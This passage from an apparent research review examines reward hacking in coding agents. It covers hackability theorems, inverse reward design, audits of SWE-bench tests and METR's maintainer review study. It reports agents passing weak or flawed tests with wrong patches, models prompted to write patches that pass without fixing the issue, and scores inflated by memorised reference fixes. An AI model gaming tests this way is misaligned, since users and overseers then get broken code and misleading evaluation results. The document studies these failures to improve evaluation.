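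The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Then an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the reward setting the weights. Each reward therefore favours changes to these frequencies in a particular direction, and if the two directions differ, some change raises one value and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or that act almost without randomness, are considered, because these sets also contain open sets.

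Finite sets of policies, which lack that freedom of movement, are exceptions. For any finite set, including the set of all policies that never act at random, there is an informative proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. The proof changes the true reward gradually until two policies that used to differ in value are tied, and stops before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' action counts must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, the one that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy.

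It is unclear which result covers a language model. The model chooses its words at random, as in the main theorem, but it can't adjust its probabilities separately in every situation, because there are far more possible texts than parameters. The set of policies it can represent therefore probably doesn't contain an open set, and Skalse and colleagues describe their account of such infinite sets as incomplete.

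Two policies are enough to show, without the theorem, how the payment tests can be hackable. One retries and charges twice, and the other charges once but fails the retry test. The tests give the first a higher score. If the owner would rather have no retry than double charges, the tests are hackable because they rank these policies in the opposite order from the owner.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

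*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by the developers of the Qwen language models, draws a much stronger conclusion. It calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective", citing Skalse and colleagues. If that is correct, any training on incomplete tests will eventually end in hacking.

The theorem doesn't support this. It concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists somewhere in the set, and it assumes nothing about how training proceeds. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the word "inevitable" for their result, but only in the sense that a bad pair must exist.

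The cleaning robot provides a counterexample to the stronger reading. Suppose it starts by cleaning each room half the time, which is worth 1.5, and is then trained on the proxy that leaves out the kitchen until the proxy score can't rise any further. The robot then always cleans the attic and the bedroom, so the result is worth at least 2, whatever happens to the kitchen. The true value may fall during training, for instance if the kitchen goes dirty before the attic and the bedroom improve much, but it ends above the starting point even though the proxy is hackable. With the proxy that rewards only the attic, the final value could be as low as 1.

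The definition is also very strict, because it counts any reversal, however small. It is symmetric, so a proxy is hackable even if it underrates only policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects their notion of an unhackable proxy as clearly too restrictive. Earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe also suggest that the definition is too strict, since optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

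Judging the result also requires a baseline. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose using the outcome if nobody deploys the agent, and call an agent detrimental only if it does worse than that. An agent trained on a hackable proxy can do better or worse than this baseline. For the shop, the baseline would be the old checkout, which sometimes timed out but didn't resend payments by itself.

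Other results come closer to the Qwen team's claim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that sustained optimisation of a fixed, incomplete proxy ends badly, provided that the requirements compete for resources as they assume. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which an extremely capable agent with a fixed proxy based only on outcomes ends in catastrophe. One example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Under the same conditions, an agent that acts at random does little harm, since even getting a change accepted takes skill, and an agent of suitably limited ability is useful. The danger therefore depends on the agent's capability as well as on what the proxy leaves out.

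The Qwen team also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour meets a given non-trivial condition. This limits automatic checking in general, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular retry module charges each order once.

When tests leave out a requirement, there is no assurance that a policy will meet it after more training, and a more capable policy may find flaws in the tests that a weaker one missed. That is reason enough to follow the Qwen team's advice to keep improving the verifier as the policy improves. In the team's own experiments, added monitoring brought measured hacking close to zero, which suggests that the advice can work.

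### Treating the request as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the thing to maximise. In the paper's example, an engineer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but tests it only in places with grass and dirt. If the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it maximises the stated reward.

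Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the assumption that Alice chose a reward that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in those places, and β is how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible goal, and after seeing her reward it uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior probabilities. Where Alice tested the robot, a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour, so her reward is no evidence that lava is safe. A cautious planner avoids places whose value differs between the likely goals, so it goes round the lava.

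An exact calculation is impractical for most problems because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written. One approximation replaces the stated reward with imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour that reward produces. The better the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it uses.

The owner who asked for a retry module is in Alice's position. She was presumably thinking of payments that had failed. For those, a module that always resends and a module that first checks the records give the same result, so her sentence doesn't favour either of them. The prior has to settle the matter, and it doesn't have to be strong. Suppose that 60% of timed-out payments have in fact gone through, and that an unwanted double charge costs the shop 50 times as much as the delay from a lookup. If *m* is the probability that the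 owner minds double charges, checking first is worthwhile when:

*m* × 0.6 × 50 > 1

This holds whenever *m* is above 1/30, or about 3%. The agent has a definite best action without knowing for certain what the owner wants.

Inverse reward design uses a single message from the human, whereas in an assistance game the robot keeps learning about the reward from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this game formally. The human and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate bonus for either. The robot asks the human a question when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption.

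Both theories assume a lot about the user. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer knows the true reward at least implicitly and chooses a stated reward that comes close to achieving it. The robot must also know which situations the designer had in mind and which other rewards she could have stated. In an assistance game, the goal stays fixed throughout. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual practice of assuming that both players know the prior, and notes that what the robot can learn from one action depends on the human's whole way of acting. For example, a request with no retry limit means something different when it comes from an owner who lists everything than when it comes from one who writes a single line.

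### Where a language model's prior would come from

The theories don't supply the prior over goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work on assistance games typically used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10^400 possible goals. Nobody can assign probabilities to that many goals by hand, and a software request might express almost as many.

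A language model is an obvious candidate for filling in what an objective leaves out, because it has learned from a great deal of code and discussion what programmers usually do. If most payment code in its training data checks for an earlier charge, the model is likely to write such a check without being asked. But common habits in public code aren't always what people want, since much of that code may be careless. The model also assigns probabilities to words, and turning these into probabilities for goals takes a further step. It may write the check because such code often contains one, without being any more cautious in an unfamiliar case.

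Reinforcement learning can then create another problem by changing the model's behavior on questions the tests give no evidence about. In the Bayesian calculation, evidence that is equally likely under two goals leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In the second case with eight attempts, the tests contained no information about whether the owner minds double charges, yet the update still made code that charges only once less likely. After training, the model may still say that double charges are bad if asked, while its code prevents them less often.

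A laboratory could reduce this problem by treating test results as only one piece of evidence about the goal, alongside the user's request and the project's records. It would then need a way to weigh the evidence, such as a second model that estimates what the user wants. That estimate would also be a proxy, and the coding model could learn to exploit its errors during training.

### What theory leaves open for each missing requirement

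An owner with an unstated requirement, such as a limit of three retries, fits the assumptions of assistance games well, because she knows what she wants. The agent can learn even from what she leaves out if it knows how often such owners omit their requirements. Suppose that 80% of owners want a limit. If 30% of those who want one fail to mention it, a request without a limit lowers the probability that this owner wants one to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.20), or about 55%. If 90% fail to mention it, the probability falls only to about 78%.

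Theory shows that an agent cannot learn this owner's limit from rewards that are equally likely whether or not the code respects it. Experiments are needed to measure how often people leave such limits unstated and whether agents ask about them at the right moment.

The rule that the shop must charge each order once is undiscovered, and the assumption that the human knows the goal holds only partly here. The owner surely knows that she doesn't want to charge customers twice, but not that a retry can do so. If she rates the finished code before any customer complains, her rating won't reflect the danger, so an agent has something to gain from reading the logs even if no test requires it. We can't predict from the mathematics whether training on ordinary tasks makes agents more or less inclined to read them. That depends on whether attempts in which the agent reads the logs also pass more often,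 which has to be measured.

Inverse reward design and assistance games both assume that a true reward exists and that someone knows it, at least implicitly. The assumption fails for the message to customers, which the owner has not yet chosen. Until she does, a posterior can at best predict her choice.

Economists have studied contracts that leave matters open on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes contracts whose parties plan to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a third party fill the gap later. When a specification doesn't say how to word a message, an agent could likewise put the wording in a setting that is easy to change and tell the owner she needs to choose it. A grader can check whether the agent did this without knowing which wording is right.

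If several people have a say, they may want different things. The owner might prefer to say nothing about the failed attempt, while her support staff want a full explanation that saves them phone calls. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that results from voting theory apply in such cases, and that people may misreport their preferences to steer the robot. More data about each person's wishes wouldn't settle whose wishes should count, so the shop would still have to decide who chooses.

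## Audits of the tests used as ground truth

The theory of incomplete objectives assumes a gap between tests and requirements. Measuring that gap requires checking individual tasks to see whether the issue, the hidden tests and the reference patch agree. Since 2024, several teams have done this for the benchmarks that laboratories use to compare coding agents, and more recently for training data. They found that some tests were too strict and others too weak.

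### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI ran the first large audit, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). In it, 93 developers with Python experience examined 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task separately. The two main questions were whether the issue was too vague for a fair test and whether the fail-to-pass tests rejected valid solutions. Developers answered each on a scale from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant that the task should be discarded.

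OpenAI used the most severe of the three annotators' answers, so a single annotator could remove a task. Under that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had vague issues and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems. It kept 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, including as many as possible that would take a developer over an hour.

The shares for vague issues and unfair tests add up to 99.4%, but the filter removed only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31% must have had both faults. This overlap makes sense because a detail missing from the issue is often what makes a test unfair. The shares are probably too high. If each of the three annotators independently rejected 10% of the sound tasks by mistake, together they would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI expected the filter to remove too many tasks and preferred that to keeping bad ones.

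One rejected task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had filed an issue reporting that a function ignored its `copy` option and asking whether they were missing something. The hidden test checks that using the option triggers a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The project's developers chose that wording after the user filed the issue, while discussing the pull request.

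The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from selecting easier tasks. But annotators were mainly asked about tests that reject good code, and could report tests that accept bad code only in an open-ended comment.

### Tasks that agents kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious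 flaws in the tests or the description.

In 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%), the tests enforced implementation details that the issue didn't mention. One example is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show declared types in its diagrams. The project's fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named helper fails, because the import fails before any test can run.

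In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for features not mentioned in the issue. For example, a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the fix they were asked for and still failed. The other seven flawed tasks (5.1%) fitted neither category.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%) and found 82 flawed, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the benchmark. It didn't audit the other 362. Choosing tasks that a model fails also raises the share with unfair tests. Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's tasks have unfair tests, and that a model fails 80% of those and 15% of the rest. It then fails 28% of all tasks (16% + 12%), and 57% of its failures are on tasks with unfair tests. These invented numbers are close to OpenAI's 27.6%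 and 59.4%, so the audit would fit a benchmark in which about one task in five had unfair tests. The same selection also tends to miss tests that are too weak, because agents usually pass those tasks.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required a Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. When a test depends on an unstated detail, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage over one that is only good at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

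### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro ended after five months, in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Experts had added requirements to each issue to try to prevent unfair tests. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

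An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and some models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, software agents ran the code and searched each project for conventions that might settle an ambiguity, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

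OpenAI sorted the defects into four types. The last column shows what each would look like in the payment case.

| Defect | What goes wrong | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the instructions don't give | The test calls a function by a name the owner never mentioned |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that the instructions omit and an agent can't reasonably infer | The test fails any module that retries more than three times |
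| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of what the instructions ask for | The test checks that the module loads but never triggers a timeout |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | The owner asks for three retries and the test expects two |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports OpenAI's example of a contradiction between a task's instructions and its hidden tests. The task, from the online book catalogue Open Library, is to write out a book's table of contents as text. The examples in the instructions have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the examples exactly fails.

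The engineers' judgements of what was wrong overlapped with the agent-assisted review's in 74% of the cases where the agents had named a type of defect. The engineers more often gave a task several labels. The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review for 4.1%. This may be because a reviewer has to decide everything a request implies before calling a test too weak, and people can reasonably disagree about what it implies.

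Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both could have missed broken tasks. But agents can sometimes pass a task that the engineers called broken. The engineers found 24.7% of the benchmark broken, not counting the 9.4% with weak tests. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some agents must have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the project or remembered the fix.

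OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### A second audit of the same tasks

The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro at Scale AI, working with another company, Reflection AI, reviewed the same 731 tasks separately. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. This is more than twice OpenAI's share, mainly because they counted more kinds of problem:

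| Main problem | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or its environment is at fault | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Over half of the 480 tasks had problems in the grading set-up, such as a script that ran a project's whole test suite when only a few tests mattered. Excluding these and the "other" row leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check whether the two audits faulted the same tasks. He argues that every leaderboard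 should come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that language models had flagged. They required the instructions to state any behaviour in the reference patch that a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They corrected faulty instructions but usually discarded tasks with faulty tests, because changing a test would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve each corrected task using only the corrected instructions.

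Of the 119 tasks repaired for an unstated requirement, 25 came from confirmed flags in earlier checks and 94 from a final review of the whole set. An audit that stops at flagged tasks, as OpenAI's did, can therefore miss many unstated requirements.

In one repaired task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to preserve application names, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that the maintainers compared solved the task, which no earlier set-up had done. Dan and colleagues examined 27 such repairs. Every earlier set-up had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the grading program and some of the agents had also changed, but the results suggest that many of the failures were due to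 incomplete instructions rather than a lack of programming skill.

On the 642 tasks in the new version, the best agent resolves 99.4% and the weakest tested resolves 87.2%. Memorization may explain some of this performance, because the fixes were public before the developers trained these models. The scores are also weak evidence of how agents handle incomplete requests, because the maintainers added the missing requirements.

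### Tests that accept wrong code

An audit of weak tests has to start from attempts that passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the 2024 screening, and in 23 of the 300 tasks in a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite.

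One task requires the charting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covers only data in which both coordinates have missing values. One agent's patch passed this test, but it stops with an error when only one coordinate has missing values. A reader could easily think the test adequate because it does check missing values.

Of the 584 patches that had passed the 26 weak tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The log parser had also misread some test results. After correcting both problems, Yu and colleagues found that 345 patches previously marked as passing across the two benchmarks were wrong. Individual scores changed modestly. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with the runner-up, and 11 of 45 leaderboard positions changed. The method works only for tasks that at least one agent has solved, which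 made up about 82% of SWE-bench Verified at the time.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran new tests on each passing attempt. A model listed the requirements in the instructions, looked for ones that the attempt might violate and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference patch passed it. A second model then checked whether the instructions called for the tested behaviour. By this standard, 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro were wrong.

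Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts across five benchmarks, but most of the attempts came from one benchmark, DeepSWE. Its designers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests, but Yao and colleagues still rejected 43.5% of its passing attempts.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a very different figure for the same benchmark. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from five top-scoring models with the reference solutions, and 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Several rounds of review by language models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as errors. Rajan calls this a lower bound, and he used different models, different attempts and a stricter rule than Yao and colleagues. Within his audit, though, most of the drop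 from 40% to 0.9% comes from judging which differences matter. Running two programs can show that they behave differently, but not whether the request rules one of them out.

Yao and colleagues treat some of these cases as faults in the prompt. One prompt described how to send output to a named file but didn't specify what should happen if the name contained a colon. The reference patch handled colons, but many agents' patches didn't. The researchers recorded this as an underspecified prompt and didn't count it against the agents. To save work, another version of their method reuses tests from one attempt on all the others. About half of the attempts this version rejected passed the full audit, and the researchers attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified prompts.

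### Weak tests in training

Weak tests inflate benchmark scores and reward the wrong behaviour in training. Rajan examined how much incorrect code tests would accept and how much they had already accepted.

Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The tests accepted such a patch on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%). A stronger model succeeded on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. Rajan first reported 28.6% for the weaker model, then corrected it because the patches counted as wrong on three tasks were in fact the proper fix. The 49 tasks come from only two projects. A patch that behaves differently from the reference can also be a valid alternative. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs that the issue mentions are counted.

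Fewer errors turn up in code that agents wrote while trying to solve the task. One public training set, from the SWE-smith project, contains sessions that its creators selected because the final patch passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of them. In 169, the patch behaved differently from the reference on a case that the issue describes, and a reviewing model judged 60 of these patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. A second model agreed on 56 and added 32 more, so the estimate ranges from 6.4%, counting patches both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting patches either did. The rate was 5.4% in another training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a newer one from Nvidia. No person labelled any of these cases. In 15 of the patches judged harmless, the agent had followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did.

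At these rates most rewarded patches are probably sound, but the errors can be serious. One patch removed security checks from a login service. Another made a cookie available to every subdomain of a website when the setting was supposed to prevent that. Only training experiments can show how much removing such examples would improve an agent.

Automatic repair introduces new errors. When Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch. A judging model rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of the repairs. Repair worked much better when he required every new test to pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one, which yielded such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

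Human review hasn't removed the problem either. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours on a new version, but when Rajan sampled 100 of its tasks, the tests for 23 of them accepted a deliberately wrong patch. The maintainers had mostly corrected instructions and had written almost no new tests.

### Why a project's own tests make poor standards

Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak often have the same origin. A developer writes tests for a pull request to confirm that one particular solution works. It is reasonable for those tests to call a new function by its name, since the function exists, and it can be reasonable to leave out a case that the developer knows the new code handles. OpenAI notes that such tests were never meant to define a standard for every possible solution, and that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between contributors and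 maintainers that an agent doesn't see.

The tests become a general standard only when a benchmark uses them to judge other solutions. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs the benchmark, warns that a sound rewrite can fail the tests, for instance because it returns a different data structure. Pull requests can also include work unrelated to the issue. In the Nvidia data, Rajan found two tasks whose tests check only the unrelated work, so a patch can ignore the issue and still earn the full reward.

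Project maintainers read the code as well as running these tests before they accept a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests.

### From benchmark tasks to everyday requests

Annotators called 38.3% of the issues vague, but that figure can't be generalized to all software requests. SWE-bench draws on 12 popular Python projects, and only on issues that led to a merged change with tests. The people who filed them were mostly writing for maintainers who knew the code and could ask questions, while the annotators had to judge whether the text alone was enough for a stranger. A shop owner who sends a one-line request is in a different situation, and the share of such requests that leave something out could be much higher or lower. To estimate it, researchers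 would have to sample real requests and find out what the people who made them wanted.

Audits can also miss a requirement that is absent from both the tests and the instructions. OpenAI's four defect types all describe mismatches between the two, so they wouldn't cover a payment task in which neither addresses double charges.

Using the reference patch as a check may not help, because the patch can have the same bug. Suppose the developer who fixed the checkout never noticed the lost responses, so the accepted code also charges twice. An auditor who suspects the problem could write a test that counts the charges. The reference patch would fail that test, so the auditor would have to discard the test under the rule that Rajan and Yao and colleagues use to exclude bad tests.

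## Expert review of code that passes its tests

A developer who has maintained a shop's payment code for years might read a new retry module and immediately ask, without a test to prompt her, what happens when a payment goes through but the response gets lost. Maintainers also know requirements that nobody wrote down, so a grader could use their verdicts as ground truth alongside the tests. When researchers had experienced programmers review agents' code, the reviewers rejected much of what had passed its tests. Some objections concerned real defects and others were matters of taste.

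### METR's merge study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only to check whether the tests reject good code.

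The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR acknowledges that they may have guessed, because model-written code has a recognisable style and the human changes were already part of their projects.

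The reviews differed from normal ones in a few ways. Automatic checks couldn't run on the old copies, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. Nobody had told the agents to write proper tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents. The maintainers often saw several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

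### The human baseline

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, chosen at random. The projects had merged all 47, and all pass the hidden tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best score an agent could expect and corrects for it:

corrected score = share of changes accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. Maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores with the correction and 34.9 points below without it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests.

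These two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would merge about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the correction. Among the changes that passed, they would merge about 40% before the correction and just under 60% after it. Descriptions of the result therefore vary. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model, which matches the uncorrected figures. METR's own figure of "roughly half" includes the correction.

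The 68% baseline used for the correction comes from only 47 reviews, and METR doesn't account for this uncertainty in its calculations. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%, so a gap remains at either end of the interval.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they accept one bad change in ten. If *g* is the share of passing changes that deserve merging, then:

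0.40 = 0.68 × *g* + 0.10 × (1 − *g*)

This gives a *g* of about 52%, compared with 59% under METR's assumption, so the correction may overstate the agents' performance. It could also understate their performance if the maintainers accepted some human changes because they recognised them, since the maintainers would then accept fewer than 68% of equally good changes by an unknown author.

METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any change that fails the tests seems reasonable for this sample. The 31 failed changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those issues. This rate of unfair tests is lower than OpenAI's audits suggest, but METR hadn't picked the changes at random.

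From older to newer models, maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Reasons for rejection

Some changes that passed the tests didn't solve the problem in the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's standards, problems that METR classes as code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed but didn't work. With Claude 4 Opus, more attempts passed the tests but failed on quality alone, so the number that maintainers would merge barely rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

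Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. If opinion explained most of the gap, agents' changes should mostly fail by a small margin. METR's averages allow a rough check, assuming that maintainers rated every change they would merge as at least 80% of the way there:

| Maintainer's verdict | Human changes | Agent changes that passed the tests |
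|---|---|---|
| Would merge | 68% | about 40% |
| At least 80% of the way, but not ready | about 17% | about 20% |
| Less than 80% of the way | about 15% | about 40% |

Near misses were about equally common for people and agents. Almost all of the gap between them comes from changes that the maintainers considered less than 80% finished. A maintainer who only disliked a change's layout would probably not rate it that low, so taste is unlikely to explain most of the gap. But each rating is still one person's judgement, and a maintainer with strong views on style could mark a working change down heavily.

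### An earlier study that counted more requirements

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, stdlib (a large JavaScript library) and hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's staff then manually reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

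The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable. For the four attempts that had passed their tests, they estimated 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, two had other quality problems, and one had an error in its core function. Most of these faults would be easy to fix, but a change has to be free of all of them. If an agent met each of five independent requirements 80% of the time, it would meet all five only 33% of the time. In the merge study, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that alone would have disqualified all four attempts here. Zero out of 15 therefore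 can't be compared directly with the later study's 40%.

One task asked for a function that slices a string without splitting emoji and other compound characters. The agent's version passed all 26 test cases, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human-written one. But it was longer and didn't use the project's existing routine for counting such characters. Tests of the output can't detect this kind of mistake, and Naur's group B made a similar one.

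### Revision and newer models

METR doesn't claim that its results show a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the merge study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also a year old.

Revision after review may help less than hoped. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents on GitHub. Projects merged 28.3% of them instantly, but agents often abandoned a change when reviewers gave subjective feedback. In some of these cases, the person running the agent may have given up, rather than the agent.

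As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of METR's study with 2026 models. The closest is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cognition had more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects turn their judgement into explicit criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the hardest subset, meeting the criteria on 13.4% of tasks. Cognition selected these tasks for difficulty, so the result doesn't show that agents have got worse since METR's study. METR's baseline also suggests that a strict enough checklist would fail many changes written by humans.

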